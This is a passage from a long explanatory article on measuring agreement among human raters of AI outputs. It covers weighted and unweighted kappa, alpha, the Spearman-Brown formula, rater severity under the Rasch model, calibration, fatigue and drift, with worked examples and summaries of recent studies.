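| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.73 | As a small miss | Yes |

A and B never differ by more than one point, so the result depends almost entirely on how a statistic counts one-point gaps. The right choice depends on how the scores will be used. If a developer averages them, small gaps in both directions largely cancel out, and the weighted kappa is the better guide. If a developer keeps only responses that score 5, a rating of 4 instead of 5 excludes a response, and the unweighted figure is the better guide. If any score of 4 or more is a pass, A and B disagree about only the tenth response.

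*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows the same spread in a real study. It tested a chatbot that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. Three raters scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for correctness. Their ordinal alpha was 0.69, their linear-weighted kappa averaged 0.60 over the three pairs of raters, and their Fleiss' kappa, an unweighted measure for more than two raters, was 0.52. All three gave the same score to 56 per cent of the answers. Farinas and colleagues explain that the raters often split between 1 and 2, and that Fleiss' kappa gives no partial credit for such splits.

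The same raters also scored groundedness, meaning whether the documents supplied to the chatbot supported its answer. The figures for groundedness were higher, with an alpha of 0.89, a weighted kappa of 0.87 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. They were also closer together, since how a measure treats near misses matters little when raters nearly always give the same score.

### When nearly all the scores are equal

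Chance-corrected statistics can be low even when raters almost always agree, if one score dominates, as it does when most responses are near the top of the scale. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two people check whether passages that a program had retrieved from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* supported 30 statements. One person marked all 30 as supported, and the other marked 29. They agreed on 97 per cent of the statements, but their kappa was 0.

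Because the first rater always said "supported", the chance of a match was the same as the share of statements that the second rater called supported, which was 29 out of 30. The actual agreement was also 29 out of 30, so kappa's numerator is zero. It would be zero no matter how many statements the second rater had rejected.

In another part of the study, the same two people rated the relevance of 30 answers about *Alice* on a three-point scale. They again disagreed about only one item, but this time their weighted kappa was 0.79 because both had used more than one point of the scale. Both gave the top mark to every answer about an anatomy textbook or a policy brief. Chance agreement was then 1, so kappa was undefined because its formula required dividing zero by zero.

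Rehman and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a statistic whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks when one label dominates. It was 0.97 for the 30 statements, which describes how often the raters matched better than a kappa of 0 does. It does not show that they worked carefully, because a rater who clicked "supported" 30 times without reading would have produced the same value. The sample contained only one suspected bad statement, too few to show whether the two raters would find the same bad statements. The kappa of 0 fairly reflects that uncertainty, although it is misleading about how often the raters agreed.

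The remedy is to collect more items with the rare label and, until then, to publish the full table of who gave which score. A rare label doesn't always make the statistic misleading. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 earlier studies in which people sorted texts into categories. In one, on negative political campaigning, people agreed on 98.7 per cent of the texts and alpha was 0.87. Those figures imply about 90 per cent agreement by chance alone, so one category was probably rare, but the raters mostly agreed on which texts belonged to it.

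### One rater or the average of several

Many projects have several people score each response and use the average. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of that average from the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R)

The formula, in which R is the reliability of one rater, follows from the definition of reliability. If R is 0.45, 45 per cent of the variation in one rater's scores comes from differences between the responses and 55 per cent is error. Averaging three raters leaves the 45 unchanged and divides the 55 by three, giving about 18. The reliability of the average is 45 ÷ (45 + 18), or 0.71. With five raters, the error falls to 11 and the reliability rises to 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes eleven raters, because each extra rater adds less than the one before.

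Dividing by k assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters overrate long answers, averaging doesn't remove this shared error. The error even raises the measured reliability, because the extra points for long answers are counted as real differences between responses.

Wong and Paritosh tested the Spearman-Brown formula on WordSim-353, a collection of 353 word pairs that 13 people had each scored from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. The ICC was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of 13. Word pairs are simpler than chatbot responses, but the test was strong because the researchers collected two new sets of 13 ratings and compared their averages, which gave a reliability of 0.94. The formula predicted the results closely from only two ratings per pair.

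Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers in language technology publish averaged scores but report the reliability of a single rater, which makes their data look less reliable than they are. The opposite error, reporting the reliability of averaged scores when each item was scored by one person, makes the raters look more reliable than they are. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, since the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the averaged figure describes the data people use. A developer that has one person score each training example needs the single-rater figure, even if an earlier trial with five people per example produced excellent reliability for the averaged scores.

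Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, report the reliability of a single rater's scores and of the average of three raters' scores. Five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Three of four trained raters scored each of 60 interpretations from 1 to 5. The reliability of a single rater was 0.49 for both nuance and coherence and 0.55 for accuracy. The reliability of the three-rater average was 0.74 for both nuance and coherence and 0.78 for accuracy.

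Even the higher figures may be slightly inflated. Han and colleagues used a version of the ICC that ignores differences in how strictly raters score and is designed for a fixed group who all score every item. Their raters rotated, so an interpretation scored by the three strictest raters would have a lower average than an equally good one scored by the three most lenient.

### Two recent results that are far apart

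*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) presents a test of language models in 30 languages. In one part, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and a judge scores from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning has survived. The judges are usually LLMs, and to check them, three professional linguists scored 300 of the results. The linguists' alpha was 0.69 overall and 0.67, 0.69 and 0.72 for the three pairs.

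In Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 chatbot responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939.

The table lists these results with the others. The figures marked "about" come from applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the published figures. The M-GATE figure is an alpha, which is not quite the same as an ICC.

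| Study | What raters scored | Raters per item | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Interpretations of interviews | 3 | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Wong and Paritosh | Similarity of words | 13 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Li and colleagues, 0-to-5 scale | Items from six benchmarks | 12 | about 0.65 | 0.957 |
| Burkert and colleagues | Sentences translated there and back | 3 | 0.69 | about 0.87 |
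| Tiwari | Responses from a small chatbot | 9 | about 0.965 | 0.996 |

The choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap between the last two rows. Burkert and colleagues also calculated Pearson's correlation, and it was 0.71, compared with Tiwari's 0.967. The width of the scale probably matters little, since it had only a small effect in Li and colleagues' experiment.

The tasks differ in ways that should affect agreement. The responses in Tiwari's study came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards. Half of the responses were under about 77 characters long, and two-fifths of the questions were about facts or mathematics. A short answer to a sum is usually right or wrong. If most of the responses were plainly bad and a few plainly good, raters could agree closely without making fine distinctions.

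The M-GATE sentences are deliberately hard. In one sample sentence, the speaker denies calling someone a liar while pointing out that the person's figures don't match the documents. A version that keeps the hint of dishonesty deserves a 5, and one that keeps only the words deserves a 3, so a linguist who overlooks the hint will differ by two points from one who notices it. The linguists gave the same score in 51 per cent of comparisons and came within one point in 79 per cent, so they differed by at least two points in about a fifth. They had a written scale, a statement of the meaning that each sentence had to keep and, for some sentences, worked examples.

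Easy material does not fully explain Tiwari's figure, however. Another two-fifths of the questions tested reasoning and writing, where people usually disagree more. On MT-Bench, which has similar open-ended questions, the reliability of a single student rater in Li and colleagues' study works out at about 0.43. Tiwari's two LLM judges also correlated with the human averages at only 0.28 and 0.34, which is surprising if the good and bad responses were obvious, though both judges were small models. Tiwari says that the nine people scored independently but does not say who they were, how they were trained or whether they had discussed examples beforehand. Until somebody repeats the study with separately recruited raters, a developer planning a project would be wiser to expect figures like those in the other rows of the table.

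The M-GATE figure also depends on which items Burkert and colleagues chose. In normal use, most of the translated sentences score near the top, but the researchers picked equal numbers from four quality bands, based on the average score from three LLM judges. They also published the linguists' agreement within each band.

| Average score from the LLM judges | Exact agreement | Within one point | Alpha |
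|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 items | 51% | 79% | 0.69 |
| From 1 to below 2 | 67% | 83% | 0.48 |
| From 2 to below 3 | 35% | 68% | 0.36 |
| From 3 to below 4 | 36% | 76% | 0.47 |
| From 4 to 5 | 65% | 91% | 0.31 |

The linguists gave matching scores more often in the top band than they did overall, yet their alpha there was less than half as high. Alpha, like the ICC, compares the raters' disagreements with the differences between items. When all the items are good, those differences are small, so even minor disagreements are large by comparison. Burkert and colleagues warn against reading much into the figures for single bands. They describe their balanced sample as a more stringent test than everyday scoring, which is true for exact agreement, but it is an easier test for alpha. The same three linguists would probably have an alpha well below 0.69 on an ordinary batch of mostly good translations.

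This also limits comparisons of alpha between studies. A project that mixes excellent responses with nonsense will get a higher alpha than one that compares two strong models, even if the second has better raters and clearer anchors.

### What "moderate" and "good" mean

Most papers label the agreement score with a word. The best-known labels come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff's rule for alpha is stricter. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies it by calling results of 0.80 or more reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 tentative and anything lower unreliable.

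On Landis and Koch's scale, the agreement between raters A and B is fair by unweighted kappa, moderate by linear-weighted kappa and substantial by quadratic-weighted kappa. Changing a single score can also change the label. If rater B had given the sixth response a 2 instead of a 3, the unweighted kappa would rise from 0.31 (fair) to 0.45 (moderate), and the quadratic-weighted kappa from 0.73 (substantial) to 0.81 (almost perfect). Ten responses are far too few to justify any of these labels, but in larger studies a small change can also alter the label when kappa is near a boundary.

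*CLARA* reports an overall alpha of 0.637 for its human raters and calls this moderate agreement. But the same value counts as substantial on Landis and Koch's scale and unreliable on Krippendorff's. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.45 to 0.76, which covers two labels on either scale.

A single overall figure can also hide criteria on which raters barely agree. *CLARA*'s raters scored seven criteria, and their alpha was 0.73 for conflict within the group, 0.11 for context and −0.09 for compatibility. The overall alpha was higher than at least five of the seven, perhaps because some criteria have higher average scores than others and pooling the scores makes those differences look like agreement. Li and colleagues found a similar effect, which they call a "reliability illusion", in their LLM judges. On the 0-to-5 scale,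 the judges' reliability was 0.944 when pooled but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on summaries. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of online comments, people's alpha ranged from 0.54 for a criterion about status to 0.81 for how respectful a comment was.

Labels such as "good" are least informative when they describe the average of several raters' scores. Han and colleagues call reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.74 "good" and "acceptable" for the average of three raters, but call the matching figures for one rater, 0.55 and 0.49, "modest". Any project can get a better label by hiring more raters. If sixteen raters each have a reliability of 0.20, which Landis and Koch would call slight, their average has a reliability of 0.80. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether averages should have their own thresholds.

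Strict thresholds would also rule out much published work. Of the 14 studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated, seven had an alpha below 0.4, averaging 0.28. The other seven averaged 0.61, still under Krippendorff's lower limit. Some of the categories in these studies may have been badly defined, and careful readers may disagree about others. A rule that accepts only high agreement would push researchers towards questions with obvious answers.

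A threshold is more useful when it is based on the decision the scores will support. A reliability of 0.45 for a single rater's scores may be enough to compare two models over a thousand prompts, because most of the raters' independent errors cancel out in the totals. It is far too low for deciding from one person's score whether a medical answer is safe to show a patient.

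## Why raters give different scores to the same response

Agreement statistics measure how much raters' scores differ, but not why. One rater may be stricter than another, avoid the ends of the scale, or let a single impression determine the score on every criterion. Two raters may also want different things from an answer. The cause matters because a calculation can correct for a rater's strictness, but it can't resolve a disagreement about what makes an answer good.

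### How each cause shows in the scores

Suppose four raters score the same five responses from 1 to 5.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rater | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Severe rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Central rater | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Rater with other priorities | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |

A severe rater usually scores every response lower than a typical rater does by about the same amount, such as one point, and ranks the responses in the same order.

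The central rater avoids both ends of the scale, which makes poor responses look better than they are and good ones look worse. The typical rater scores response 5 three points higher than response 1, while the central rater scores it only one point higher. *Central scoring* therefore hides differences between models. A manager who checked only averages would miss this problem, because the central rater's average of 3.4 is close to the typical rater's 3.6.

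Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, examined scores from 1 to 7 that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries for OpenAI. They looked for raters who were severe or lenient and for raters who kept to the middle of the scale. Most raters were close to average in severity, but at least three were consistently lenient and at least three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Severity is relative to the rest of the panel, and most of these raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence, while the three severe ones spread their scores more widely. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether the severe raters were harsh or were reading more carefully than everyone else.

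The *halo effect* occurs when one impression of a response affects its scores on every criterion. In a 1977 experiment by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students who saw a lecturer behave warmly liked his accent and appearance more than students who saw the same man behave coldly. Similarly, a rater who likes a response's friendly tone may score its accuracy higher. The scores for different criteria then rise and fall together, although this may also happen because good responses tend to be good in several ways.

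To find out whether the link between tone and accuracy scores comes from the rater or from the responses, a researcher can correlate one rater's tone scores with the same rater's accuracy scores, and then with another rater's accuracy scores for the same responses. If the correlation is 0.8 within one rater and 0.4 between two, much of the link probably comes from the rater. A more direct test is to make one quality of a response worse and see whether the scores for the others fall, as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* did.

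The last rater in the table puts the responses in a different order, so shifting or stretching the scores would not restore the typical order. The rater may disagree with the others about what makes a good answer, or may have clicked carelessly. If the rater scores the responses again a week later, the new scores should be similar only if the first ones reflected a settled opinion. It also helps to check whether the raters who like response 1 agree with each other on other items. If they do, perhaps because they all prefer short answers, they probably share a standard.

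Raters who agree about a fault can also give different scores because they deduct different numbers of points for it. In *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) collected the marks that university instructors gave to students' research proposals. One criterion, scored from 0 to 2, was whether a proposal stated a clear research question. One instructor gave a draft 1 and another gave it 0, although both wrote that it had no clear question. If a project recorded only the scores, its researchers could not tell that the instructors agreed about the fault.

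### The many-facet Rasch model

The *many-facet Rasch model* is a statistical model that estimates the quality of responses and the severity of raters together. John Linacre, who works on the theory of testing, published it in 1989, extending a model of exam questions by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It predicts how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

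log (chance of a score ÷ chance of the score below) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The left-hand side is a *log-odds*. If a rater is three times as likely to give a 4 as a 3, the odds are 3, and their natural logarithm is about 1.1. When the two scores are equally likely, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Negative log-odds mean the lower score is more likely.

*Quality* is a property of the response, *difficulty* of the criterion, and *severity* of the rater. A better response is more likely to get a high score from any rater, and high scores are rarer on a difficult criterion, such as coherence in SummEval.

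Each step on the scale, such as the step from 4 to 5, has a *threshold*. If raters reserve a 5 for exceptional responses, that step has a high threshold. Some versions of the model give each rater a separate set of thresholds, which makes it possible to detect central scoring. A central rater's thresholds are far apart, because this rater gives scores outside the middle of the scale only to very bad or very good responses.

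Suppose models X and Y write equally good responses, each with a quality of 1.5, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5. The thresholds for the steps up to 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A panel with a severity of 0 scores all of X's responses, and a stricter panel with a severity of 0.5 scores all of Y's.

For model X, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its raters are about 1.65 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For model Y, the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its raters are equally likely to give either score. The same calculation for every step produces the following scores.

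| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, ordinary panel | 0% | 6% | 26% | 42% | 26% | 3.87 |
| Model Y, strict panel | 2% | 13% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 3.46 |

A strict panel makes Model Y look about 0.4 points worse than an equally good rival. Scoring more responses wouldn't help, because the panel would be strict about those too, and the larger sample would only make the false gap look more certain.

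The Rasch model can't correct these scores either, because they fit a stricter panel exactly as well as a worse model. To tell which it is, the developer has to give both panels some of the same responses. If the lower-scoring panel also scores the shared responses about 0.4 points lower, the analysis can attribute the gap to severity and estimate equal quality for X and Y. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend this kind of overlap and mention three to five raters per response as typical. A simpler protection is to divide each model's responses between the panels at random from the start.

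The same paper tested whether the Rasch adjustment changes a real ranking, using 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. By plain averages, a version of Google's T5 ranked highest among the language models, and a model trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

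Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's analysis shows that the method of calculation can change which source ranks first, but it doesn't establish which ranking is right. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater would lower every source's average equally. Much of the change in ranking may therefore have come from something other than severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source separately, so a quality score of zero may not mean the same thing for every source.

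The usual forms of the model also make strong assumptions about raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that these forms treat a rater as equally severe on everything they score and from the first item to the last, although severity can drift. A single severity value would not describe a doctor who scores medical answers strictly and poems leniently.

A good deal of variation remains even after the adjustment. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the SummEval scores of three experts and five crowd workers. Once the model had allowed for quality, difficulty, severity and thresholds, a typical human score differed from its prediction by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale. Large differences were more common for coherence than for relevance. Cong and colleagues warn that the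 remaining variation may reflect a poorly fitting model or a pattern the model leaves out, as well as honest disagreement. Halo is one such pattern, since the formula has no term for it.

### Raters who treat some items or groups differently

*Rating the Raters*, published in August 2026, adds terms to the Rasch model to account for varying rater severity. It uses 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had scored on ten questions, which range from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for mass killing. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3, answered the same questions about some of the comments. The study then places the language models on a scale built from the human answers. The method would work the same way for AI responses.

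A higher score here means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is one who is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, but to different degrees. Llama 3.3 had a severity of −1.27 and GPT-5.4 had −0.18, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider comparison of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

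A single severity figure does not show which questions produce the differences, so the study added a term for each pairing of a model with a question. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant. The models were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their overall severity predicted, and mostly less likely to answer that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65 per cent of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. *Rating the Raters* suggests that the models read the questions about extreme content more literally than people do.

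The study ran the same kind of test for the groups that the comments were about, and 82 of 126 terms were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the models' general severity predicted, and generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

These differences are measured against human judgement, which may be uneven. If the human raters tended to overlook abuse of Muslims, nine fair models would produce this same result. The test can show that models and people treat a group differently, but not which of them is biased.

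A developer could run the test on human raters of AI responses by including a term for each pairing of a rater and a type of prompt. The test would need many scores from each rater, because if someone has scored only four medical answers, low scores may just mean that all four answers were bad.

The thresholds in *Rating the Raters* also show why high agreement can be misleading. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, some higher steps had lower thresholds than the steps beneath them, so the five answers didn't form an orderly scale. The models still agreed fairly closely on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.76.

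### Disagreement as error and as information

Researchers who train raters to agree, or settle disagreements by majority vote, assume that each response has one right score. That assumption is reasonable for matters of fact. For example, one criterion in *Exposía* was whether a proposal included its metadata. Every proposal did, and all the disagreement came from one instructor who had misapplied the criterion, so there was no reason to preserve those scores as a separate point of view.

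Statistics can reduce errors of this kind without discussion among raters. According to *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), statistical models of raters produce better training data for classifiers than majority voting. Such models can estimate how accurate each rater is and give more weight to the accurate ones, even when they are outnumbered.

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues describe an opposing approach, *perspectivism*, which treats differences between raters as part of the data. An average can hide these differences. If half the raters give a joke a 5 and the other half find it insulting and give it a 1, the average is 3, a score that nobody chose and the same average as for a joke that everyone found mediocre. Cucco and colleagues use a statistical model that groups raters by their scores and gives each text several scores instead of one.

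Some of these differences are linked to raters' backgrounds and beliefs. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that people who scored high on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Earlier research cited in *Rating the Raters* found that people score a comment differently when it targets a group they belong to.

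Those studies concern posts by people, but raters also frequently disagree about whether a chatbot's response is safe, according to the technology site The Decoder. It reports new research in which the usual three to five raters per example were often too few, and says that a majority vote discards their differences of opinion.

The choice of raters can change what counts as quality. Cong and colleagues compared Rasch quality estimates from seven LLM judges with those from people. Using the same LLM scores each time, they found a correlation of 0.41 when the human panel included both experts and crowd workers, and 0.69 when it included only the experts.

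The other side's best reply also comes from Sap's findings. The raters with racist beliefs disagreed with the rest consistently, and the disagreement reflected a real difference in outlook, yet few developers would want to train a chatbot to accommodate it. Raters' consistency is therefore not enough reason to give their view weight. Another objection is statistical, since a difference between three older raters and three younger ones may reflect the six individuals and have nothing to do with age.

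A perspectivist can answer that a developer who discards the racist scores has still decided whose standards count, but that other people can examine this decision if the full spread of scores is on record. Under a majority vote, the result depends on who happened to be hired.

The perspectivist case is strong for offence, tone and many questions of safety, but weak for whether a date or a dose is correct. Keeping each rater's scores takes very little effort and allows either kind of analysis later, whereas someone who receives only the averages can't recover the disagreement.

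### What calibration changes and what it costs

*Calibration* is training that teaches raters to use a scale in the same way. Raters usually score some practice items separately, discuss their disagreements, and then score another set. Some projects keep only the people who pass this second test.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), which includes unusually full figures, examined whether chatbots' replies to people seeking mental health support might encourage dependence. Three experts wrote a guide with 20 criteria and agreed on reference scores. Seven raters with clinical training each made about 400 practice judgements, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and made about 400 more.

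Six of the seven raters moved closer to the experts, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points, and their average agreement with the experts rose from 74.2 to 78.8 per cent. Among those six, agreement rose from 68 to 76 per cent for the rater who had been furthest from the experts, and from 81 to 83 per cent for the closest. The seventh rater's agreement fell from 69.9 to 69.0 per cent, and the team dropped that person from the panel.

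This is evidence of a modest improvement. Including the seventh rater reduces the average gain from 4.6 points to 3.8. The two rounds used different practice items, and no comparison group did both rounds without the workshop, so easier items in the second round or practice from the first could explain part of the gain. People whose first result was low by chance also tend to do better the next time.

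The experts spent 40 hours calibrating their own scoring and writing the manual, at a cost of $2,500. Training the raters took 15 hours and $1,500, and the main scoring took 163 hours and $6,528. Preparation used a quarter of the hours and 38 per cent of the money. Much of that cost is fixed, so if the team had scored ten times as many responses with the same raters and no further training, preparation would have been about 6 per cent of the total cost. A long project would probably have to repeat some of it.

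Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research on large pools of trained essay markers at testing companies, many of them in the job for years, which found few large differences in how harshly they scored or how they used the scale. The markers' long careers may explain this consistency as much as their training does, since people who score erratically may not stay. AI developers, by contrast, often hire raters for temporary projects.

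Even regular meetings don't guarantee that raters will agree when the scoring guide is complicated. In Zyska and colleagues' project, marking one proposal on 36 criteria took an hour or two. One group of instructors met weekly to discuss difficult cases, and a second later marked the same drafts after watching a recorded calibration video and talking to experienced members of the first. The average alpha between the groups was only 0.20, partly because nearly everyone gave the same score on some criteria.

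The two groups also had different instructions. The first group, which was marking for real grades, was told to settle any doubt in the student's favour, and the second was not. The first group's average score for how well a proposal described its problem was 0.31 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2. That is a larger share of the scale than the false gap between models X and Y. The rule about doubt is a likely cause, although the second group also contained more senior staff.

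Discussing disagreements can help raters write rules that others can use. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had two professors and two doctoral students judge whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma. Exact agreement was 66 per cent over four rounds, though the later rounds deliberately included harder texts. The team settled every disagreement by discussion and wrote rules based on the results, such as how to tell a text that displays stigma from one that merely discusses it. Language models given these rules were less likely to label a text as stigmatising when the team had found no stigma.

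However, the "correct" answers in that test came from the same discussions as the rules, so the models may only have learned the team's habits. Badawi and colleagues' results have the same weakness, because the three experts who set the reference scores also wrote the guide and the training material. Raters whose scores moved closer to the experts' had learned to score as those experts do. If the experts had all wrongly believed that direct advice is harmful, the workshop could have raised agreement just as much.

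To show that calibration makes scores more accurate, a project needs a standard that is independent of the training. It could plant known errors in some responses and count how many the raters catch before and after the workshop. It could also get reference scores from experts who didn't help write the guide. A third option is to calibrate two panels separately. If the members of each panel agree with one another but the panels disagree, at least one panel has learned a shared habit of scoring rather than how to score accurately.

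Discussion also makes it less effective to average the scores later, because people who have talked through the same cases may make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove those. Saving the scores from before the discussion at least makes it possible to check which way the group moved, and whether it moved towards the best-informed member or the most persuasive one.

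## What changes when a rater scores for a long time

Calibration can give raters a common standard on the first day, but some may have drifted from it by the thousandth response. Four processes can change scores during a long project.

*Fatigue* is a loss of attention or effort from long or repetitive scoring. A tired rater misses a wrong date they would have caught in the morning. *Drift* is a change over time in how a rater uses the scale. After reading 500 fluent answers, a rater may start giving a 3 to answers whose fluency would have earned a 4 in the first week, even though they are reading just as carefully. *Practice* makes raters faster and often more consistent, because they no longer have to look everything up in the guide. A *sequence effect* occurs when one item affects the score of the next, as when a decent answer looks poor after an excellent one.

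| Process | Scores when an item comes back | Time per item | After a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Change more often late in a session | Often falls as raters skim | Recovers |
| Drift | Move mostly in one direction | May not change | Stays |
| Practice | Match more closely | Falls, then levels off | Mostly stays |
| Sequence effect | Depend on the item before | May not change | Little difference |

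Fatigue and drift are harder to tell apart in real data. A tired rater who overlooks errors will also score too high, which looks like drift until the rater has slept and the scores fall again.

### Signs in the data

The most direct test is a *hidden repeat*, an item the rater has already scored that comes back later disguised as a new one. Suppose two raters give the same scores to six responses, and those responses later come back to both of them.

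| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score, both raters | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Second score, rater C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Second score, rater D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |

Each rater gave the same score both times in two of six cases, and the other four scores changed by one point. All of C's changes were downwards, which suggests drift, while D's were two up and two down. The share of matching scores is the same for both raters, so publishing only that figure would hide the difference. A correlation would also miss a shift that changed every score by the same amount.

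Kocmi and colleagues ran a trial of Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark a translation's errors before scoring it. A typical passage took 34 seconds, and raters became about 0.17 seconds faster with each one. The researchers attribute this to learning. Response times are easy to collect, but they can't show on their own whether the raters were also reading less carefully.

A steady pace is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't rule out fatigue. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, and the researchers timed each comparison. Nobody's pace suggested fatigue, but in a survey afterwards three of the seven said they had been tired. One of them thought being tired would have changed their answers, and two said "maybe".

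The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds to read two stories of about 530 words each and answer six questions about them. That is nearly 600 words a minute, more than twice an ordinary reading speed. The researchers kept this student's answers, both because the student was an experienced professional reader whose pace never changed and because leaving them out changed the results by less than two percentage points. The second reason is stronger, because a student who skimmed every pair would also have a steady pace.

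Sequence effects need a different test. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score texts from 0 (wholly factual) to 100 (wholly subjective). One rater said that, after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and so scored the next text lower than they otherwise would have. This would be a *contrast effect*, in which an item's score shifts away from the previous item's score. The opposite, a shift towards the previous score, is called *assimilation*.

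One person's recollection is weak evidence, but Gailit and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and offensive language. To look for the effect in existing scores, a researcher can subtract the other raters' average for each item from this rater's score and check whether the difference depends on their average for the *previous* item. If the items came in random order and the previous item has no effect, the two should be unrelated. Correlating each score with the one before it would be misleading, because a rater who drifts gives neighbouring items similarly high or low scores even when neither affects the other.

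### Longer runs and falling agreement

A rater who has stopped thinking may click the same answer repeatedly, so researchers also look at *runs*, which are unbroken strings of identical labels or scores. The labels "neutral, neutral, negative" contain a run of two and a run of one.

The most detailed recent evidence on runs of scoring comes from sentiment labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label that three students gave to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The students, all native speakers, labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After 65 practice tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

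Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa assumes that chance would spread the labels evenly, so with five labels, pairs of students matched about 94 per cent of the time in the first batch and 68 per cent in the seventh. The overall kappa was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by the usual convention for this statistic. That figure alone does not show that agreement was much lower in the last three batches than in the first four.

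Over the same period, the average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the practice batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch, and agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling on autopilot.

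Runs also depend on which labels the tweets deserve, however. If labels come in random order, the average run is:

average run = 1 ÷ (1 − chance that two labels match)

The table applies this to three mixtures of labels. The middle row is the mixture in the finished dataset, and the other two are invented.

| Largest, middle and smallest label | Average run by chance | Runs of five or more in 500 tweets |
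|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.50 | about 4 |
| 43%, 42%, 15% | 1.62 | about 8 |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 1.83 | about 13 |

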